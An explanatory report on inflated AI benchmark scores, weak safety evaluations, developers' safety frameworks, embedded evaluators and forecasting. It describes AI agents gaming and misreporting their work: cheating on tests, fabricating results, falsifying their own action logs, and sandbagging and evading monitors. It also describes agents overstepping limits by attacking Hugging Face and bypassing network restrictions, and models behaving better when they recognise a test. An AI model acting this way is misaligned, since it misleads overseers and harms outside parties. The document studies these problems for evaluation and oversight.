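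METR still judged that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR had access under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information.

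OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation, R&D World reported. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and shared such behaviour. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Once developers train models to lower the rate of detected cheating, that metric can fall while cheating continues.

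### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that scores AI agents on exploiting known weaknesses in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

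Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, the group could produce the answers the test required. But the agents' messages and written reasoning show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer and disqualify them. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked, more than at stealing answers. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected.

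Manheim proposes secret metrics because uncertainty about the scoring can discourage gaming, but here the agents investigated what they were uncertain about. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. Testers use these records to find cheating, so even a few false entries weaken later checks.

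METR inferred the agents' motive from what they wrote, which may leave out the real causes of their behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions except where noted.

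In a smaller case at AISI, a faulty setup also made a task impossible. The model tried to reach AISI's test infrastructure from an outside service and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) supports the idea that cheating spreads among agents. Vaid ran experiments that gave 20,111 agents programming problems with one faulty test. When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

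A teammate's cheat gives an agent a working method, and the label "accepted" suggests that the method is allowed. Vaid found signs of both effects. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked "rejected", but they copied it much more often when it was marked "accepted". Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

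### Time and token limits

In the earlier illustration, a shorter deadline led an organisation to inflate its scores instead of making real improvements. AI models also work under limits on time or on tokens, the small units of text that they read and write. Whether tighter limits make them cheat more is an open question, because no known published experiment varies a real limit and counts the cheating.

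Experiments with other kinds of pressure give mixed results. Ozer and Nti mentioned time pressure only in their hypothetical dilemmas. In the programming tasks, they told some models about repeated failures and threatened others with shutdown. In their planned analysis, pressure seemed to raise cheating, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. In a later, unplanned analysis of the three models that had cheated in the planned study, the cheating rate rose from 68% to 86% after the message about repeated failure and did not change after the shutdown threat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that threatening models with punishment or replacement if they lost puzzle games had less effect than expected.

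Real failure may do more than threats to make models cheat. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit after failing, the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. *Breaking Bad* (2026) tracked a pattern of internal activity associated with a task going badly. The pattern grew stronger shortly before the cheating in 85% of transcripts that contained it. But the pattern reached the same level at some point in 73% of transcripts without cheating, so it can't identify cheating on its own.

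The effect of task difficulty is also unsettled. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on 20 tasks and found that more of them tended to cheat on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks, perhaps because a model has to understand the code before it can cheat. If so, a tight token limit could prevent cheating as well as honest work. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked on their schemes for days, which a tight limit would not have allowed.

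Impossible tasks are poorly suited to testing whether deadlines cause cheating, because no amount of extra time makes an honest pass possible. A better experiment would use solvable tasks with an optional shortcut, like many in BaitBench, and assign token limits at random. If models cheated more under tighter limits, and honest solutions were still possible at every limit, the deadline would be the likely cause.

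## Safety evaluations tied to thresholds and release dates

METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating while testing how much work the model could do. Developers use similar tests to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The leading developers have written rules for these decisions, called safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

A framework names a danger, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes the capability threshold at which it would become serious. The developer tests each new model against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must take certain precautions before releasing the model or, in the most serious cases, before developing it further.

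OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits (methods of attack) for them without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the general goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

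Developers usually prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capability, because crossing a threshold like this brings costs and delays. On tests of good behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or stays within its instructions, they prefer high scores. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of this testing takes place inside the companies. The people who grade a model therefore often work for the company that wants to sell it.

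### When a low score is convenient

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model to show the most it can do. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, even if every number in the report is accurate.

Suppose a framework sets its threshold at solving half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at each task. It solves 10% of the tasks with one attempt at each, and 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten independent attempts. Six attempts give 47% and seven give 52%, so a tester who stops at six reports that the model is below the threshold. An attacker can keep trying, so the result from many attempts is a better guide to the danger.

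A poor harness, a small token limit or the model's refusals can also lower the score. A model that refuses to write an exploit gets no marks for it, although someone may later find a way around the refusal. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI therefore gave versions of its models both with and without safety measures to outside testers in cybersecurity and biology.

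A high score on such a test is much better evidence than a low one, because a working attack proves that the model can carry it out, whereas a model may fail only because the testers didn't try hard enough. OpenAI had evidence of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical on 1 September 2026. In expert-led tests, Astra attacked a well-defended web browser, escaped the isolated area where the browser runs web pages, and executed commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

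Contamination raises scores on safety evaluations as it does on sales benchmarks, but here a higher score makes a model look more dangerous. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

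### Too little time

In a short test, testers find fewer dangerous abilities and fewer lapses in behaviour, so a convenient result is more likely on both kinds of evaluation. A fixed release date adds the pressure described in the deadline illustration, and press reports suggest that OpenAI gave in to that pressure more than once.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet its launch date. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.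 Both accounts relied largely on unnamed people. The efficiency claim is plausible for tests that a computer can run and grade, but less so for evaluations in which an expert has to explore what a model can do.

Outside evaluators had only weeks of access, even in good cases. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, surveyed developers on the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One answered more than three weeks and another more than two.

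Testing time matters most for rare failures. If a model breaks its instructions in one task out of 1,000, a tester who runs 500 tasks has a 61% chance of seeing no failures. After 3,000 tasks, the chance is 5%. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n, so 100 such tests can't rule out a rate of 3%. For a model that handles millions of tasks, that would mean 30,000 failures per million.

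Even a long test can come too late. Until recently, outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may use a model for months before the public does, and the risk then depends on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour and would benefit from earlier access, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

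### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognising that it is being tested, can produce a flattering result however long the test runs. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of situations that it takes to be real, recognises a share w of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Then

measured misbehaviour = m × (1 − w)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises 20% of tests, testers record misbehaviour in 8% of cases. If the next version recognises 60% of tests and is otherwise the same, they record 4%. The developer could announce that it had halved misbehaviour, although users would notice no difference.

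In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence that this can happen. They tested a form of training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In OpenAI's model o3, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across tests that differed from the training. But the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they were being tested, and in experiments that varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

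Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes later joint work which found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users asked for. If so, a developer that trains against its own behaviour tests may also teach the model what those tests look like.

GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved into traps, in which a model could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff's work, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

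OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a change that weakens this evidence. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test on purpose (sandbagging) and to evade its monitors, the monitors did not detect this. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is evidence of what it can do, not of what it normally does.

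The trap result depends on whether Astra attacked anything, so silent reasoning would not have hidden an attack, but Astra could have recognised the trap. The simulated coding tasks came from real work and were probably harder to recognise as a test, but some of the fall in flags could have come from reasoning that gave the monitors less evidence. Because the two tests have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence of a real improvement than either result alone.

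Evaluation awareness can also lower scores on tests of dangerous capability, as may have happened with a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary on the model's documentation, notes that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Its scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly, while one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model detected that it was being tested and held back, consciously or not. But the results may also differ because the groups used different tests, since a model can improve at some biological tasks and get worse at others.

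### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise because a model is more capable in general, even with little work on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmark results with general abilities such as knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A developer could therefore build a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

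If a safety benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with a measure of general ability, general ability accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in models' safety scores. To estimate how much a developer's safety work added, a researcher can predict each model's safety score from its general ability and subtract the prediction from the actual score. If a new model scores 75 and the prediction was 74, only one point might come from safety work, even if the previous model scored 60.

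The rise from 60 to 75 may reflect a real improvement. A model that knows more may give fewer wrong answers about medicine, which helps its users. The score is misleading only as evidence that the developer has become better at making models safe. This matters because some dangers grow with ability, and a benchmark that rises automatically as models improve can't show whether safeguards are improving as fast as those dangers grow.

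Not all safety test scores track ability in this way. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were its most capable models yet for cybersecurity, but they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of aligned behaviour (behaviour that fits what the developer and users want). They did worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, until OpenAI adjusted the models. Tests are more informative about safety work when a more capable model can do worse on them.

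A safety test may also be too simple. According to Kumari, Anthropic argued in research published in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in practice. A user can gradually change the context until a model gives an answer it would have refused at the start. A high refusal rate on single prompts may therefore be accurate but still overstate the model's safety in long conversations.

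### Changing the rules

Developers can change the safety frameworks they write for themselves. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, it added that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Fortune (2025), this clause drew criticism because a developer could point to the least careful company to justify relaxing its own rules. The argument for the clause is that a company that keeps burdensome rules when others don't may lose customers to a less careful rival without making the world any safer.

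Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped this pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is a clear case of a company weakening a safety commitment that might have cost it money. Anthropic changed what happens after a bad result, which can matter as much as changing the threshold.

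The change could make testing more honest. In the pass-mark illustration, people cheated only if they gained more from it than they lost. If crossing a threshold no longer forces a company to stop work, its staff have less reason to avoid finding that a model has crossed it. The public may get a more accurate warning but less protection. No evidence yet shows whether Anthropic's reports have become more candid as a result.

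OpenAI was also revising its safety framework while Astra approached the Critical threshold, as Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026. OpenAI did not raise the threshold above Astra's abilities, though the timing could have allowed it to. The definition it applied in September matches the one in the April 2025 version. Meanwhile, OpenAI had added monitoring that increased its computing needs by about 20%, a large expense given how much it spends on computing.

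### Astra and the release that OpenAI cancelled

Commercial pressure does not always decide the outcome. OpenAI did not find Astra just below Critical, the result such pressure would favor, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back larger training runs for future versions until late August. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, initially to a small group of testers.

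But the rating did not stop the release. OpenAI announced the rating together with its own conclusion that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and released the model two days later. OpenAI therefore decided both whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the resulting duties had been met, although its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by two outside organizations, AISI and Apollo Research. A Critical rating also has some commercial value, because security companies can infer from it that the model is very good at finding flaws.

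By late October, OpenAI had released another model that meets the Critical threshold, GPT-6.1 Terra, to paying ChatGPT users and developers at half the price of its predecessor, with the protections built for Astra. A framework should allow a dangerous ability to become widely available only with safeguards, as happened here, but if these safeguards don't work, the threshold only delayed the danger by weeks.

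OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that safety tests can override a release date. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 and expected it to be much better at working without human help. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and tried to act beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI accepted these poor results even though good ones would have been convenient. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users.

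Caution was in OpenAI's commercial interest too. After a summer of incidents, releasing a model that deceived its users might have hurt the business more than a delay would have. Days before the cancellation became public, the company had also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because one of them had got around its network restrictions. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. The cancellation therefore shows that a bad result can stop a release when the company is under close scrutiny, but it is less clear that the same result would have stopped one in 2024.

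OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Its documentation, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says that GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The way GPT-6.1 reported its work was one of the two reasons OpenAI held it back. GPT-6.2 could still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, because OpenAI compared it with the earlier GPT-6. OpenAI has not published a pass mark for honest reporting, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the existing standard or was released under a lower one.

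### Safety cases

Under an ordinary threshold, a developer may continue unless tests show that a model is dangerous, so weak tests favour release. If the developer must instead make a convincing safety case before continuing, weak tests count against it because they leave the case unproven. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

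Safety cases can also cover training. A model may do harm before anyone prepares it for release, as the Hugging Face incident showed, so a developer would have to make the case before starting a risky training run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a partial version of this. OpenAI has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, as well as a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. It also trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

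However, OpenAI writes these safety cases about its own models. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A company that badly wants to proceed can persuade itself with a weak argument as easily as with a weak test, so safety cases help only if outsiders can read and dispute them.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Outside evaluators have often worked under the developer's control. In November 2025, OpenAI published parts of its contracts with these evaluators, which required them to get its written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI said it used this review to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered to pay all its evaluators, in money or free use of its models, and some declined the money. It promised that no payment depended on the results.

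In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators in their companies. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

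The later agreements give evaluators more freedom, but they differ a good deal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced access for METR on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators a month later. The table shows some of the terms.

| Evaluator and developer | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access much like an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information |
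| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited reviews | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI can request removals, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Anthropic can remove information from METR's reports, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models work, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Apollo Research and Transluce can also tell readers how removals affected their conclusions. The right to comment on removals does little harm to a developer that has nothing to hide, and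 it makes it harder to remove a bad result without anyone noticing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how much control OpenAI keeps. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because some of the worst risks may arise before release. The full findings will go to the board committee that oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, but not to the public.

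Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The fourth evaluator, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire but was turned down.

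Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on the company for future invitations still has a reason not to offend it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the underlying problem is that nobody has settled who will pay for the work (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

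Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs may tell evaluators less, and access to documents can't fully replace what those employees know.

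Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But regulators send those examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but an auditor that a developer picked and paid would still have a reason to be lenient. A public body could avoid this by choosing the auditor and charging the developer a fee.

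## Forecasting from scores that are also targets

Auditors can test only existing models, but governments and companies also have to plan for future ones, often by extending the trend in past scores.

Inflated scores can distort such a forecast in three ways. The trend is too steep if scores have risen faster than ability. The forecaster may also overestimate the real-world effects of reaching a given score, such as weeks of research without human help. Finally, if the forecast is judged by an inflated score, it can look right even though the condition it was meant to predict has not been met.

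### Two trends for the same models

Suppose testers score the best available model once a year on a public test and on an equally difficult held-out test, whose tasks developers have never seen.

| Reading | Public test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 40 |
| After one year | 60 | 52 |
| After two years | 80 | 64 |

The public score rises by 20 points a year, so a straight-line forecast reaches 90 half a year after the last reading. The held-out score rises by 12 points a year and is 26 points short of 90, so it would take about 2.2 years at that rate. By the second-measure formula, 40% of the public gain does not carry over to the held-out score.

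Both dates can be right. Half a year is the better estimate of when the public score will reach 90, because whatever has inflated that score will probably keep inflating it. The better estimate of when models will be able to do 90% of such tasks is 2.2 years.

Three readings are too few to support a single date, so the forecaster should give a range. Suppose each held-out reading is typically off by 3 points. The fitted line is then typically off, t years after the last reading, by

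3 × √(1/3 + (t + 1)²/2)

This error grows with t because a small mistake in the slope shifts the line more the further it is extended. A date belongs in the 95% range if the line's value on that date differs from 90 by no more than 1.96 times this error, which gives a range of 1.3 to 3.9 years. If the readings are typically off by 5 points, the range widens to 0.9 to 6.6 years. It extends further on the late side because lowering the growth rate delays the date more than raising it by the same amount brings the date forward.

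These ranges cover only measurement error and assume that progress is linear. Because no score can pass 100, many forecasters instead extrapolate the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), which makes progress flatten near the top. With the same readings, that method gives 0.9 years for the public test and 3.3 years for the held-out test. A reasonable forecast of real ability would be one to four years, with a warning that it could take longer.

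### A break in the trend

Suppose the best scores on a public test were 16, 28 and 40 in the three years before developers began to advertise them, and 60 and 80 in the two years after. Growth rose from 12 points a year to 20. A single line fitted to all five scores has a slope of 16 points a year, which describes neither period, so a forecaster should fit the two periods separately.

A test that attracts customers also attracts money and staff, so real progress may speed up at the same time as the break. The break alone is therefore not evidence of inflation. If the held-out score kept rising by 12 points a year, the extra 8 points are probably inflation. If it also sped up to 20 points a year, the faster trend is real.

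Some breaks are a single jump. If the public scores after the break had been 60 and 72, inflation would have added 8 points once, and growth would then have returned to 12 points a year. The scores would be too high, but the later trend would still be usable. Forecasters need at least two scores after the break to tell a jump from a steeper trend.

Testers often write a held-out test only after people have begun to doubt the public one. They can still get scores for earlier years by running old models on the new test, as long as developers keep those models available, whereas Koretz and colleagues could not go back and test the pupils of 1986.

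### Combined indices and spent benchmarks

Forecasters often use an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, puts benchmark results on one scale and adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty. Such an index is harder to inflate than a single benchmark score. If it were a plain average of 20 benchmarks, 10 points of inflation on one of them would raise it by half a point. But if developers train for the style of benchmarks in general, all 20 scores are inflated together and averaging doesn't remove the error.

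An index that combines several benchmarks can also remain useful after some of them are saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near its maximum, so that it no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked, describes what happened to MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with about 90% for human experts. Many later models scored in the high 80s. Anyone who relied on MMLU alone after 2023 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped, so a saturated benchmark can lead forecasters to underestimate future progress.

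To replace a benchmark that is no longer useful, testers run some of the same models on the old and new tests, then use those models' scores to put the new test on the old scale. This step can carry inflation into the new scores. If the shared models' old scores were 5 points too high, every later score will also be 5 points too high.

Developers also keep their own versions of the index. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's estimate. The periods differ, so the higher figure is not a sign of inflation. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is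 Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it.

### From an index to real work

The index has no natural unit, so forecasters translate it into a time horizon like METR's, often for a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index in this way to estimate that the most powerful available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

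Naam compared such index-based estimates with records of real work inside Google and OpenAI. Models reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. He puts the estimates at 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI one.

Much of this gap may come not from inflation but from mistakenly treating a horizon measured on METR's tasks as if it described a working day at OpenAI. METR's task lengths are the times a generally skilled programmer would need, and METR thought an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. METR also used only tasks that a computer can grade, which leaves out a lot of ordinary work.

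A forecaster could correct for a constant gap. A gap of a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 4.3 months per doubling, real work would trail the index-based estimate by a little under two years. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If so, no fixed correction would work. But four months is a short period, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as the models improved.

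### When forecasters expect too little

The record of past forecasts is a strong argument against discounting all forecasts of AI progress because scores are inflated.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. Late in 2025 it asked them to predict the best future score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert seems to be "substantially underestimating" progress. Cutting the 14% forecast by 40% to allow for score inflation would have lowered it to 8.4% and made the error larger.

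A reader's comment on the post warns that the result came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the four best earlier models solved one each. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because a model with a one-in-15 chance on each problem would solve five or more only about once in 450 attempts at the full set.

The panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026, when the Institute asked how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours. Experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, superforecasters' was 3.5 and the public's was 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR runs this test itself, so a developer's choice of what to publish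 can't explain the result.

Expertise has not reliably prevented forecasting errors. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, described in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions settled by mid-2025, which covered subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Both groups underestimated progress on MMLU and two other AI benchmarks.

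*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the leaders of AI companies slightly faster. Todd himself had also expected slower progress. He advises assuming that whatever those leaders expect within six months will take six to 18 months.

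In contrast, the combined forecast for 2025 in a survey run with the AI Futures Project was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. One participant, who wrote about the survey on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had expected benchmark scores to be somewhat higher than they were and revenue to be much lower. A developer can't raise its revenue by training on test questions, so the higher-than-expected revenue suggests that customers were getting something useful, although enthusiasm can also make people buy.

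*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. Although they were grading their own work, they did not choose the most favorable method, since averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% initially.

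Underestimating a score and overestimating what it means are separate errors, and one person can make both. In the example at the start of this section, the last public score was 80, and real ability, as measured by the held-out test, was 64. Someone who had predicted a public score of 70 and taken it as a measure of real ability would have been 10 points too low on the score and 6 points too high on ability. A discount for inflation belongs in the estimate of ability from the score, and its size should come from a second measure of the same ability.

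### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI said in a livestream that it aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026. It declared the goal met on 6 September, "according to our measurements". OpenAI chose the target and the date, and it also measured the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI does not seem to have shortened the tasks to meet the deadline, because Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) had already described the intern in March as handling tasks that take a person a few days. However, Heaven called the intern "autonomous", whereas OpenAI's September definition includes human direction.

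The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system "can" do three-day tasks whether it completes one in ten or nine in ten. OpenAI's figures for shorter tasks are consistent with either reading. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with "under human direction", but far from working alone for days.

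In November, OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Between March and October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly by type of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* relays figures showing that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models.

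Because of these differences, the overall success rate depends on what researchers delegate. If they split their requests equally between those two kinds of work, the agents would succeed 54% of the time. If monitoring grew to 80% of requests, the rate would rise to 69% without any improvement in the agents. A shift toward harder requests would lower the rate and hide real progress. OpenAI warns that the mix of requests may have changed.

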